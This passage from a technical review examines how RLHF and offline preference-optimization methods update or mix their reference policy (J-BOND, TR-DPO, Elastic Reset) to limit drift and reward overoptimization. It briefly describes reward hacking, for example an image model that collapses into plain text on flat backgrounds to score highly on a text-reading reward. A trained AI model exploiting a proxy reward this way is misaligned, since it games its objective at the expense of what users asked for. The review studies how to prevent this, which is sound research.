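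The average also moved more slowly than $m = 0.99$ suggests, because the training code updated it only every ten steps. The reference thus trailed a steadily moving policy by about 1,000 steps, and after 1,000 steps of training 37% of it still came from the initial weights. By the speed formula, directions with $a\beta\lambda \approx 0.001$ would move at half speed. It is unknown whether many directions were that sensitive, because none of the experiments measured the curvature, and the Adam optimizer rescales each gradient, so $a$ can't simply be set to the nominal learning rate.

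### Averaging against copying with a learned reward

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method from Google DeepMind, uses an EMA reference with a learned reward model. It trains a policy to imitate best-of-$n$ sampling, so that a single response is about as good as the best of $n$. Imitating a large $n$ directly would require many samples per prompt, so *BOND* imitates the best of two responses from a reference, moves the reference toward the improved policy, and repeats. The best of two best-of-two responses is a best-of-four response, so $n$ doubles with each round that is solved exactly.

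The practical version, J-BOND, does the following for each prompt:

1. Draw one response from the policy and two from the reference.
2. Make the better of the two reference responses more likely under the policy.
3. Score the policy's own response −2.77 if the reward model ranks it below both reference responses, and 0 otherwise. Subtract its log-ratio to the reference, and use the result in a policy-gradient step.
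4. Move the reference toward the policy with $w = 0.02$.

J-BOND's reward depends on the reference, unlike the fixed reward in the tilt calculation above. As the reference improves, beating it becomes harder, and the same difference in quality counts for more. With exact solutions and blending in log-probabilities, each update multiplies $n$ by $1 + w$. The KL of best-of-$n$ grows with $\log n$, so drift should rise linearly with the number of updates. Sessa and colleagues observed a linear rise in training, although real updates are far from exact.

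Before introducing the average, they tested copying the policy into the reference every 1,000 steps, using small T5 models on a summarization task. Repeated rounds with $n = 2$ or $n = 4$ had essentially the same trade-off between reward rank and drift as single runs with a fixed reference and $n = 4$, 8 or 16, as the exact theory predicts. Copying let the policy keep moving without a large $n$, but it didn't improve the trade-off.

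Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B for conversation and compared a moving-average reference ($w = 0.02$) with one reset to a copy of the policy every 50 steps. Proxy reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the policy drifted clearly less with the average. They measured drift as KL from the initial policy, so the moving reference doesn't distort the comparison.

The linear model provides a possible reason, if we assume that sampling noise gives the weights a random kick at every step. The penalty gradually undoes each kick, except for the part that the reference has absorbed in the meantime. With a moving average, the same fraction of every kick remains, $(1-m)/(1-m+a\beta\lambda)$. With copying, a kick just before the copy remains in full, while the penalty has almost undone one from the start of the round. The variance from independent kicks grows with the sum of the squares of these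 fractions, so unequal fractions produce more random movement than equal ones at the same average speed.

At $a\beta\lambda = 0.09$, an average with $1-m = 0.01$ and a copy every 111 steps both let the policy advance at a tenth of its free speed, but copying produces about five times as much drift from noise. In a less sensitive direction, with $a\beta\lambda = 0.01$, both methods let it advance at half its free speed, and copying produces only about a fifth more drift from noise. The average therefore reduces drift most in directions where random movement adds the most KL. This reduction would raise proxy reward at equal drift, but that gain is unrelated to the accuracy of the reward model.

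The two references in the Gemma experiment also differed in speed. An average with $w = 0.02$ trails a steadily moving policy by about 49 steps, while a copy every 50 steps trails by about 25 on average. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger pull of the older reference. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty raised proxy reward at a given drift without improving gold reward. Sessa and colleagues likewise got a better trade-off between reward and drift when they added a further KL penalty toward the moving reference.

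*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also compares averaging with copying, in models that predict what a robot's cameras will see. A moving average with a gradually increasing $m$ was only marginally better than a copied reference, and not on every metric. Averaging therefore can't be expected to give a large advantage in every setting.

Sessa and colleagues also compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, which they ran with a fixed reference and $\beta$ values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and drift than REINFORCE at all four values. But J-BOND also changes the reward and the loss, so the comparison doesn't show what the EMA reference contributed. The $\beta$ values are coarsely spaced, each ten times the last, but a finer search would change the result only if it found a better trade-off for REINFORCE rather than another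 point on the same curve.

Neither this comparison nor the one between averaging and copying includes a gold reward. Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1, and the 7-billion-parameter version outperformed a similarly sized Mistral model in safety and instruction following. This shows that the method can produce a competitive model, but no version of Gemma 1.1 trained with a fixed reference is available for comparison.

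### Fast references and exploitable rewards

More recent tests with easily exploited rewards come from image generation. Zhu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text, with the reward computed by a program that reads text in images. When the reference followed the model quickly, the reward rose faster, but the KL from the initial model became large and unstable. The images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds, which earned high rewards but left out the rest of the prompt.

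Zhu and colleagues used other scores, on prompts not used for training, to detect this kind of failure. One was ImageReward, a model of human preferences. DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference and no penalty toward the initial model, reached 97% accuracy in drawing text, but its ImageReward score fell from 0.87 before training to −0.81. They took this result from an early checkpoint because DiffusionNFT's images became worse with further training. Their own method reached 92% accuracy and kept the ImageReward score at 0.87.

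Their method slows the reference down during training. For the text-drawing task, $m$ starts at 0.25 and reaches 0.999 by about step 150 of 720, after which the reference hardly moves. *SIFR* (2026) instead recommends $m = 0.5$ per round for image generators, and automatically adjusts the penalty strength to keep the model's distance from the reference near a set budget. This budget limits how far the model moves in a round, but it doesn't limit drift over the whole run unless a fixed reference is added, which *SIFR* treats as optional.

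Zhu and colleagues add a penalty for distance from a fixed reference, a version of the initial model that uses guidance to follow prompts more closely. A larger weight on this penalty slowed training but generally produced better-looking images. Their method also differs from DiffusionNFT in its loss, so the higher ImageReward score can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

The algebra for exact rounds shows what combining the two references should do. Let $\beta$ be the penalty toward the moving reference and $\beta_0$ the penalty toward $\pi_0$. If the moving reference has a tilt of $s$, the best policy for the round has a tilt of

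$$\frac{1+\beta s}{\beta+\beta_0}.$$

As the reference follows the policy, both tilts approach $1/\beta_0$. A run with $\pi_0$ as its only reference and a penalty of $\beta_0$ has the same optimum. Under exact optimization, the fixed penalty therefore determines the optimum, and the moving reference affects only how quickly the policy reaches it.

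## Updating the reference in offline preference optimization

Offline preference optimization trains a policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. It doesn't generate new responses or score them with a reward model. The reference policy is part of the loss rather than a separate penalty, so updating it changes the training target.

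The best-known offline method, direct preference optimization (DPO), builds on the closed-form solution for a fixed anchor. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, solve that formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels. What remains is $\beta$ times the margin

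$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

which measures how far the policy has shifted the odds towards the chosen response, compared with the reference. DPO minimizes $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, averaged over the pairs. The policy thus doubles as a reward model, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its implicit reward.

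If three quarters of people prefer $y_w$, the expected loss is lowest at $\beta h = \log 3$, which is a margin $h$ of about 22 at $\beta = 0.05$. If every label favours the same response, the loss has no minimum and the margin can grow without bound for any $\beta$. Identity preference optimization (IPO) avoids this by minimizing $(h - 1/(2\beta))^2$, which gives the margin a finite target. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) compares each response's implicit reward with a baseline instead of with another response, and can weight bad responses more heavily than good ones.

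### Overoptimization without a reward model

Offline training has no separate reward model to exploit, but quality still tends to rise and then fall as the policy drifts further from the reference. One likely reason is that the loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and many different policies can produce the same margin.

Suppose the reference gives the chosen and the rejected response a probability of 20% each. One policy changes these to 40% and 4%, another to 10% and 1%. Both make the chosen response ten times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. But the second policy has moved 29 percentage points of probability to responses that nobody compared, and some of those may be terrible.

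Real training often resembles the second policy in the example. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, note that the probabilities of both responses usually fall during DPO. They connect this to the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference's own responses, which equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ and so falls as the policy moves away from the reference. Developers usually train the SFT model on chosen responses, so these are typical of the reference and should tend to lose probability. This does not always happen, since the first policy made its chosen response more likely.

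The chosen response's probability declines because the model uses the same weights for both responses. If each response had its own logit, a DPO step would raise one logit and lower the other by the same amount, and the chosen response would always become more likely. In a language model, the two responses often share many words and phrases, so making the rejected response less likely can also make the chosen one less likely. Ackermann and colleagues call this effect likelihood displacement and note that it does not occur in on-policy methods such as GRPO.

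### The trust-region methods and the curvature argument

Gorbatovski and colleagues propose updating the reference during offline training. They call the methods TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO, where TR stands for "trust region", a zone around the latest reference where each stretch of training takes place. A hard update resets the reference every $\tau$ steps, and a soft update applies the moving-average rule with mixing weight $w$ ($\alpha$ in their notation). Training takes 3% to 7% longer than with a fixed reference.

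Their case for moving the reference rests on the curvature of the loss. With $s = -\beta h$, the matrix of second derivatives of the DPO loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(s)\,\nabla^2 s + \sigma(s)\,(1-\sigma(s))\,\nabla s\,(\nabla s)^\top\right].$$

At the start, $s = 0$ and the factor $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$ is 0.25. At $s = -4$, which is a margin of 80 when $\beta = 0.05$, it is about 0.018. The factor on the first term, $\sigma(s)$, falls from 0.5 to 0.018. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that once the loss is this flat, a policy whose chosen responses have begun to lose probability can hardly reverse the decline. A reset returns $s$ to zero for every pair and restores the curvature.

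The gradient makes this explanation less convincing. Each pair contributes

$$-\beta\,\sigma(s)\,\nabla \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)},$$

and the reference affects only the weight $\sigma(s)$. A reset raises the weight of a well-separated pair from 0.018 to 0.5, but the pair still pushes the policy in the same direction. If that push was lowering both probabilities, it now does so with 28 times the force. What a reset can change is the balance between pairs, because those that the policy had already separated regain the same weight as those it still gets wrong. It isn't obvious why this would protect the chosen responses.

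Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller $\beta$ also keeps $\sigma(s)$ closer to 0.5 at a given margin. But plain DPO still overoptimized in their experiments at $\beta = 0.01$, a fifth of their usual value. This result does not isolate the effect of keeping $\sigma(s)$ near 0.5, because a smaller $\beta$ also lets the margin grow further.

The argument is even weaker for IPO and KTO. IPO's second derivatives include a term that doesn't vanish as the margin nears its target, and Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't derive the curvature for KTO.

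### What is left of the anchor

In IPO, an exactly solved round sets the margin from the latest reference to $1/(2\beta)$. The next round starts from zero with the same target, so after $k$ rounds the margin from $\pi_0$ is

$$\frac{k}{2\beta} = \frac{1}{2(\beta/k)}.$$

Training for $k$ rounds with penalty $\beta$, updating the reference after each round, has the same target as training against a fixed reference with penalty $\beta/k$. For example, three rounds at $\beta = 0.01$ give a margin of 150, as would a single run at $\beta \approx 0.0033$. The same rule holds for DPO when its labels are mixed enough to give it a finite optimum.

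However, the equivalence is weaker than in RL, where the exact solution determines the probability of every response, so equal effective penalties give equal policies. In offline preference optimization, the exact solution determines only the margins on the training pairs, and policies with equal margins can behave very differently, as the earlier example showed. Updating the reference can therefore work better or worse than using a smaller $\beta$, even if every round reaches its optimum.

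The strength of the anchor under soft updates depends on how often they happen. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe a soft update at every training step, with $w = 0.6$ in most of the Pythia experiments. If the policy moves steadily, the reference then trails it by $(1-w)/w$, or about two thirds of a step. For $s$ to reach even −0.1 at $\beta = 0.05$, the margin would have to grow by 3 at every step, or by 1,500 over 500 steps. So $\sigma(s)$ would stay near 0.5 for every pair, and $\beta$ would mostly just rescale the gradient. The Adam optimizer largely cancels such rescaling, so the anchor would have almost no effect.

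Their results suggest that the reference moved less often than this. Changing $\beta$ clearly affected how far the soft-update runs drifted, but it should have had almost no effect with such a short lag. A lag of two thirds of a step is also comparable to copying the policy every two or three steps, yet they found training unstable when they copied it more often than every 16 steps.

The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used training library, describes TR-DPO as mixing the weights only after a chosen number of steps. EasyDeL's *dpo config*, from another library, sets this interval to 64 steps by default. With $w = 0.6$ and an interval of 64, the reference would trail the policy by about 74 steps on average. Reproducing the soft-update results therefore requires knowing the interval as well as $w$.

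### Results on dialogue and summarization

Gorbatovski and colleagues first tried the methods on a toy decision problem with nine paths. They trained a tiny recurrent network on three of the paths, then on a single preference between two of them, and repeated this with 100 random seeds. With a fixed reference, DPO and IPO moved probability to the seven paths outside the pair. With a moving reference, the chosen path became more likely and the other seven less likely. KTO showed no overoptimization with either a fixed or a moving reference. The DPO and IPO results support the idea that moving the reference can keep probability on the chosen response, but the experiment lacks a control with a smaller $\beta$.

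They then trained Pythia models on Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR. For each base method, they used the value of $\beta$ that had given the best trade-off between quality and KL on Anthropic-HH. GPT-4 compared 500 responses from each moving-reference model with those of its fixed-reference counterpart. The table shows wins minus losses in percentage points.

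| Method and model size | HH, $w = 0.6$ | HH, reset every 512 steps | TL;DR, $w = 0.6$ | TL;DR, reset every 512 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO, 2.8 billion | +10.0 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +5.4 |
| TR-DPO, 6.9 billion | −5.6 | +2.2 | −7.8 | +8.4 |
| TR-DPO, 12 billion | +4.0 | +5.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |
| TR-IPO, 2.8 billion | +8.8 | +13.2 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| TR-IPO, 6.9 billion | +1.2 | +2.2 | −9.0 | +14.3 |
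| TR-IPO, 12 billion | −1.6 | −0.4 | −9.0 | +9.2 |
| TR-KTO, 2.8 billion | +3.0 | +6.8 | +4.0 | +6.4 |
| TR-KTO, 6.9 billion | −0.4 | −2.0 | +6.8 | +15.0 |
| TR-KTO, 12 billion | +3.4 | +8.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 |

With 500 comparisons, each difference has a standard error of about four points, so many of these results could be noise. Resets did better than soft updates overall, winning 15 of 18 comparisons. On TL;DR, soft updates lost five of nine.

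The large gains from resets on TL;DR are puzzling because the reference was reset only once. One pass through the 73,396 training pairs at a batch size of 128 takes 573 steps, and the reset came 61 steps before the end. By then the learning rate had fallen to about 13% of its peak. If it fell linearly to zero, those 61 steps account for only 1.4% of the sum of the learning rates over the run. It would be surprising if so little training produced a 15-point advantage. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the advantage, but Gorbatovski and colleagues report no repeated runs for these models.

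Other results also suggest instability. On Anthropic-HH with the smallest model, TR-KTO beat KTO by 40.4% to 33.6% with a reset every 512 steps. With a single reset at step 1,024, KTO won by 79.0% to 11.8%, although less than 4% of the summed learning rate remained after the reset. Either a late reset can ruin a KTO model, or something else differed between the runs.

Gorbatovski and colleagues chose $w = 0.6$ and the 512-step interval after trying 12 settings of TR-DPO on TL;DR and 13 on Anthropic-HH with the smallest model. On TL;DR, only these two settings passed the significance test, with p-values of 0.0488 and 0.0491, which is weak evidence given that 12 were tried. On Anthropic-HH, their p-values were much lower, at 0.0007 and 0.0079.

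### Results with Llama 3

The clearest gains came from Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback, a general set of preference pairs. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 as judge. For AlpacaEval 2, they used the win rate adjusted for response length.

| Base method | AlpacaEval 2, fixed | $w = 0.8$ | Reset every 32 steps | Arena-Hard, fixed | $w = 0.8$ | Reset every 32 steps |
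|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% | 15.9% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% | 17.8% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% | 12.5% | 14.9% | 14.3% |

The moving reference raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by up to 9.5 points for DPO, 15.1 for IPO and 2.3 for KTO, and Arena-Hard scores by up to 5.4, 3.3 and 2.4 points respectively. It made little difference to jailbreak resistance or to average scores on general knowledge and reasoning.

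Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scores for the fixed-reference models from an earlier paper whose setup they copied, so differences in code or hardware could affect the comparison. But they also ran DPO with different reset intervals, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 20.3% with one reset to 21.7% with three, 24.3% with seven and 27.7% with 14, then slipped to 26.4% with 29. An inaccurate baseline can't explain this trend, because all of these runs used a moving reference.

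However, a weaker penalty could explain the gain. If each round reached its optimum, 14 resets would divide the effective penalty by 15. Keeping the reference fixed and sweeping $\beta$ down to a fifteenth of its original value would test whether the gain requires moving the reference, but Gorbatovski and colleagues report no such sweep for Llama 3. KTO scored best, at 20.7%, with a single reset, so more resets don't help every method.

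### Quality at equal KL

They did run such a sweep with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic-HH. For each method, they trained models at several values of $\beta$ with a fixed reference, with $w = 0.6$, and with a reset every 512 steps. They measured KL from the SFT model on the full test set. GPT-4 graded responses to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. They plotted the average grade against KL.

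Models trained with fixed and moving references had similar quality at low KL. At higher KL, the fixed-reference models began to decline earlier, and the moving-reference models reached a higher peak. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that "simply lowering the $\beta$ coefficient is insufficient". They made the right kind of comparison for that claim, but the evidence is thin. It comes from 150 prompts and one judge, and they chose $w$ and the reset interval partly using the same grades.

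Longer answers probably don't explain TR-DPO's advantage, though GPT-4 may favour them, because TR-DPO usually produced shorter responses than DPO at similar KL. The exception was the soft-update run at $\beta = 0.01$, which repeated words, so training with a moving reference can also fail.

TR-DPO at $\beta = 0.03$ ended at about the same KL as plain DPO at 0.01. An epoch on Anthropic-HH takes 1,256 steps, which is enough for two resets and therefore three rounds. If each round were solved exactly, three rounds at 0.03 would have an effective penalty of 0.01, so we would expect the two runs to end at the same KL. The match may be a coincidence, since the last round was short and had a low learning rate. But TR-DPO's responses received higher grades at this KL, which a change in penalty strength alone can't explain.

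In training logs for these values of $\beta$, both the chosen and the rejected responses kept higher probabilities with a moving reference. TR-DPO had therefore probably moved less probability to responses outside the dataset, which may explain the difference. Because TR-DPO produced better text even though it suppressed the rejected responses less, Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that keeping probability near the data matters more than suppressing rejected responses. The logs are consistent with that explanation, but they don't show that the change in curvature caused the difference.

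### A near tie in a later comparison

Ackermann and colleagues included DPO and TR-DPO in the TL;DR experiment where resets had greatly improved GRPO. The table gives the win rates for both methods, again judged by the gold reward model.

| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 45.9% | 45.5% | −0.4 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.0% | 66.6% | −1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 48.5% | 49.7% | +1.2 |
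| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 71.6% | 73.4% | +1.8 |

Resets made almost no difference, even for the three models where they had clearly helped GRPO.

Ackermann and colleagues speculate that resets help so little here because DPO has no reward model with sharp maxima to avoid. This is plausible because, although DPO has an implicit reward, training never searches for new responses that score highly on it. It would also explain why the two studies have to explain the benefit of resets differently, since likelihood displacement doesn't occur in GRPO and the flat-optima argument doesn't apply to DPO.

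The tie could have a simpler cause. Ackermann and colleagues don't report the reset interval for TR-DPO or the values of $\beta$ they tried for either method. If the only reset came near the end, as it did in the earlier TL;DR experiment, training would have been almost identical for the two methods. The results also conflict less than they appear to, because on the one model and task that both studies share, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on TL;DR, the earlier advantage was only about five points, with a standard error of four.

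### New references and fresh preference pairs

Other offline methods update the reference between stages of training. Stepwise DPO (sDPO) divides an existing preference dataset into parts and trains on them in turn, using the model from one part as the reference for the next. It needs no new labels, but it still weakens the penalty. As a simple illustration, consider IPO's target margin, which is 10 when $\beta = 0.05$. Suppose training on the first part produces an average margin of 6 on the pairs in the second part. The second stage would add only 4 with the original reference, but it adds 10 with the new one. The total is then 16, which is the target of a fixed reference with $\beta \approx 0.031$.

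Iterative DPO also changes the data in each round. The current policy generates new responses, people or a reward model label them, and the policy is trained on the new pairs, often with its latest version as the reference. Some pipelines also merge checkpoints between rounds. If the labels follow a single reward and the pairs cover every possible response, new pairs don't change the exact solution, and $k$ rounds still have an effective penalty of $\beta/k$.

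Fresh pairs can help because, in practice, no dataset covers every response. Once a policy has moved probability away from both responses in the old pairs, it writes text that those pairs barely cover. After a reset, it still trains on the same comparisons. Sampling from the policy adds its new mistakes to the dataset, where annotators can reject them. Fresh pairs therefore address the cause of offline overoptimization more directly than a new reference does.

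A second Llama 3 experiment gives some indirect evidence that a moving reference may mainly compensate for pairs that don't match what the policy writes. Gorbatovski and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned model, had it write eight responses per prompt, and used a ranking model to pick the best and the worst as a pair. On these pairs, a moving reference improved DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by at most 3.2 points, compared with 9.5 on the ready-made pairs. DPO's Arena-Hard score rose 2.1 points with soft updates and fell 0.2 with resets. But the starting model was different too, and KTO showed the opposite pattern, gaining 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the model's own pairs and 2.3 with the ready-made ones.

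Four runs, combining an old or new reference with old or fresh pairs, can separate the effect of updating the reference from the effect of fresh data. The fixed-reference runs should follow the $\beta/i$ schedule to match the effective penalty of the moving reference. If fresh pairs help equally with either reference, the gain comes from the data. If the new reference still gives better text at the same drift, it has a benefit that neither fresh data nor a smaller $\beta$ can provide.

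## Pulling the policy or its reference back toward the start

When the reference is updated by copying or averaging the policy, the effective penalty keeps falling and only the length of the run limits drift. Other methods pull the policy or the reference back toward the initial policy, $\pi_0$. Elastic Reset periodically replaces the trained policy with an average of its earlier weights. A mixed reference is a blend of the current policy and $\pi_0$ rather than a copy of the current policy.

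### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, add two replacements to an ordinary RL run:

1. Copy the initial weights $\theta_0$ into the policy $\theta$ and into an average $\bar\theta$.
2. After every training step, update the average: $\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$.
3. Every $n$ steps, replace the policy with the average: $\theta \leftarrow \bar\theta$.
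4. Immediately afterwards, set the average back to the start: $\bar\theta \leftarrow \theta_0$.

PPO's value function keeps its weights. A KL penalty is optional, and the average never serves as its reference. Zhang and Ba point out this difference when they compare the method with their own. Each of the three experiments below uses two resets.

The idea comes from deep RL for games and simulated robots. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) showed that an agent can overfit its first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones. One agent that made 100,000 updates on its first 100 data points never recovered. Periodically reinitializing the network's last layers, while keeping the stored experience, raised the mean of the middle half of scores on 26 Atari games from 0.380 to 0.478. RLHF usually stores no past experience, so Elastic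 Reset keeps the value function instead, and it returns the policy to averaged weights rather than random ones. The parallel is loose, because overoptimization comes from training too long on a faulty reward, not from overfitting early data.

### Translation through English

The first experiment trains two small models as a chain. One translates French into English, and the other translates that English into German. The training data contain only French–German pairs, so the English can degenerate as long as the German is right. Noukhovitch and colleagues score both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. They use the English score instead of KL to measure how far the policy has strayed.

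| Method | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| RL (REINFORCE) | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| RL with KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| RL with continued supervised training | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Policy reset to the initial weights | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| Policy reset to the average, average never reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

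Elastic Reset scored 0.3 points lower than the KL penalty on German and 5.5 points higher on English. After the first reset, at step 23,000, the German score recovered within 5,000 steps, while the English score did not fall back to its earlier level. These scores are averages over five runs, and the difference in English is far larger than the variation between runs.

The setup favours resets in a way that ordinary RLHF does not, because the English-to-German model that supplies the reward keeps learning when the French-to-English policy is reset. Training only the English-to-German model, with the French-to-English policy frozen, gained 7.0 of the 9.1 points that Elastic Reset gained, so resetting the French-to-English policy puts little of the progress at risk. The KL penalty was also unusual because it measured distance from a separate small language model trained on English text, not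 from $\pi_0$.

### Film reviews and technical answers

The second experiment is closer to RLHF. GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, completes film reviews, and a classifier rewards positive sentiment. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts real reviews, so a rise in perplexity indicates how much of its original language ability it has lost. The model started at a sentiment score of 0.489 and a perplexity of 32.45. Elastic Reset ended at 0.611 and 33.32, and PPO at 0.596 and 33.45. The standard errors are about 0.02 for sentiment and up to 0.40 for perplexity, so the differences in final scores are too small to show which method is better. Over the whole run, though, the curves show Elastic Reset reaching lower perplexity than PPO at each level of reward.

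In the same experiment, Noukhovitch and colleagues also ran PPO with fixed values of $\beta$ from 0 to 1. Larger values gave a better trade-off between reward and perplexity but slowed training. Elastic Reset matched the best of these PPO runs without any KL penalty, and did better with $\beta = 0.001$. Retuning $\beta$ alone therefore doesn't match Elastic Reset's best result, at least within the same number of steps. But these runs were compared on proxy reward, so a reset may do no more for gold reward than the KL penalty did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

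Either replacement alone also beat PPO, but combining them worked better than using just one. Of the two, resetting to the average worked better at low reward, and resetting straight to $\pi_0$ worked better at high reward.

In the third experiment, StackLLaMA, the researchers trained LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions from StackExchange, with a reward model fitted to users' upvotes. Both methods used $\beta = 0.02$. Here they did measure drift as KL from the initial policy. Elastic Reset did as well as PPO or slightly worse at low reward, and drifted clearly less at high reward.

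| Model | Gain in reward | Perplexity | HumanEval, first attempt | HumanEval, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| PPO | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% | 10.7% |
| Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% | 13.0% |

The best evidence here that Elastic Reset preserves something of value comes from HumanEval, a set of programming problems checked by running the code. PPO lowered the first-attempt score by 3.2 points, while Elastic Reset did not lower it. However, HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap is about five problems. The final scores also slightly overstate Elastic Reset's advantage, because its training ended 80 epochs after the second reset, while the PPO model had been moving away from $\pi_0$ for all 600 epochs.

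### How far back a reset goes

The size of the pull depends on how much of $\theta_0$ the average still contains when it replaces the policy. After $n$ updates that share is $m^n$. In the translation experiment, $m = 0.99$ and $n = 23{,}000$, so the share is about $10^{-100}$. If the policy moves steadily, the average trails it by about 99 steps, so a reset would undo less than half a percent of the distance covered. Setting the average back to $\theta_0$ would make no difference by the next reset.

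The two averaging variants tied in the translation table, which fits this calculation. They gave different results on the film reviews, however, which suggests that the code updated the average less often than after every gradient step. If it did so once per epoch, with $m = 0.995$, the average would still contain 92% of the initial weights at each reset on the film reviews and 27% on StackLLaMA, which would be a strong pull in both cases. Reproducing the method requires knowing the update interval.

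If the average did move at every step, a reset would barely move the policy back toward the start, so the jump in English quality after a reset needs another explanation. Noisy gradients scatter the weights around their general course, and averaging over the last hundred steps cancels much of that scatter. The reset would then improve the English by removing noise.

Noukhovitch and colleagues found that varying the reset frequency barely changed the trade-off curves on the film reviews, but they list sensitivity to this frequency among the method's limitations. They chose the frequency by watching for signs of overfitting.

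### Quality beyond the training reward

On StackLLaMA, the reward in the table is an average over three reward models, two of which were not used to train the policy. The three models differ only in their random seeds and were trained on the same upvotes, so they probably share many errors. The sentiment experiment reports perplexity but has no second measure of success. The BLEU scores compare text with human translations and do not depend on any learned judge, but they come from the experiment least like RLHF.

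Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that scoring a policy with the reward model it was trained on can hide overoptimization, and they say the proper remedy is a gold reward model. Noukhovitch later took part in a comparison that used one, run on TL;DR by Ackermann and colleagues. But those runs reset the reference and not the policy, so their gains can't be credited to Elastic Reset.

### A reference that mixes the initial and current policies

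Instead of moving the policy back, a developer can keep part of $\pi_0$ in the reference. At the start of each round, the new reference is

$$\pi_{\text{ref},t}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1-w}\,\pi_t(y \mid x)^{w}.$$

This geometric mixture averages the log-probabilities of the current policy and $\pi_0$, with weight $w$ on the current policy. At $w = 0$ the reference stays fixed at $\pi_0$, and at $w = 1$ each round begins by resetting the reference to the current policy. The mixture always uses $\pi_0$, whereas an EMA reference blends the policy with the previous reference, which has itself moved.

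Suppose the current policy is an exponential tilt of size $s_t$. The mixture then has a tilt of $w s_t$, and solving the round exactly adds $1/\beta$:

$$s_{t+1} = w\,s_t + \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

Starting from $s_0 = 0$, this gives after $k$ rounds

$$s_k = \frac{1-w^k}{\beta(1-w)}.$$

As $k$ grows, $w^k$ goes to zero and the tilt approaches $1/(\beta(1-w))$, so the effective penalty converges to $\beta(1-w)$. The policy never drifts further than it would in a fixed-reference run solved exactly with this penalty.

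With $\beta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.9$, the effective penalty approaches 0.01, which is a tilt of 100. The tilt is 10 after the first round, 19 after the second and above 50 after the seventh. After 44 rounds it is within 1% of its limit. Plain resets at the same $\beta$ would reach 100 after ten rounds and add 10 more in each later round.

In the earlier example with three responses, a mixture with $\beta = 1$ and $w = 0.2$ settles at a tilt of 1.25, where gold reward peaked. But the developer would have to know where the peak is to choose $w$, and could then set the matching fixed penalty instead.

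Writing out the KL divergence explains why the limit exists:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref},t}) = \beta(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \beta w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) + \text{constant}.$$

A penalty toward the mixture is the sum of a fixed penalty toward $\pi_0$ and a moving one toward the latest policy. The moving part has no gradient at the start of a round, just as the penalty has none after a plain reset. If the code recomputes the mixture before every update, only the fixed part contributes a gradient, and training follows the same gradients as an ordinary run with penalty coefficient $\beta(1-w)$. In this version, the equivalence doesn't require exact optimization.

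Averaging log-probabilities is practical for language models because software can combine the two models' scores for each next token. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of a reference model and an already aligned one to control how strongly further training aligns the reference. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the method cut token use by 54.63% without lowering performance. The paper does not use the combination to limit drift over repeated RL rounds.

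### Nash-MD and preferences that form a cycle

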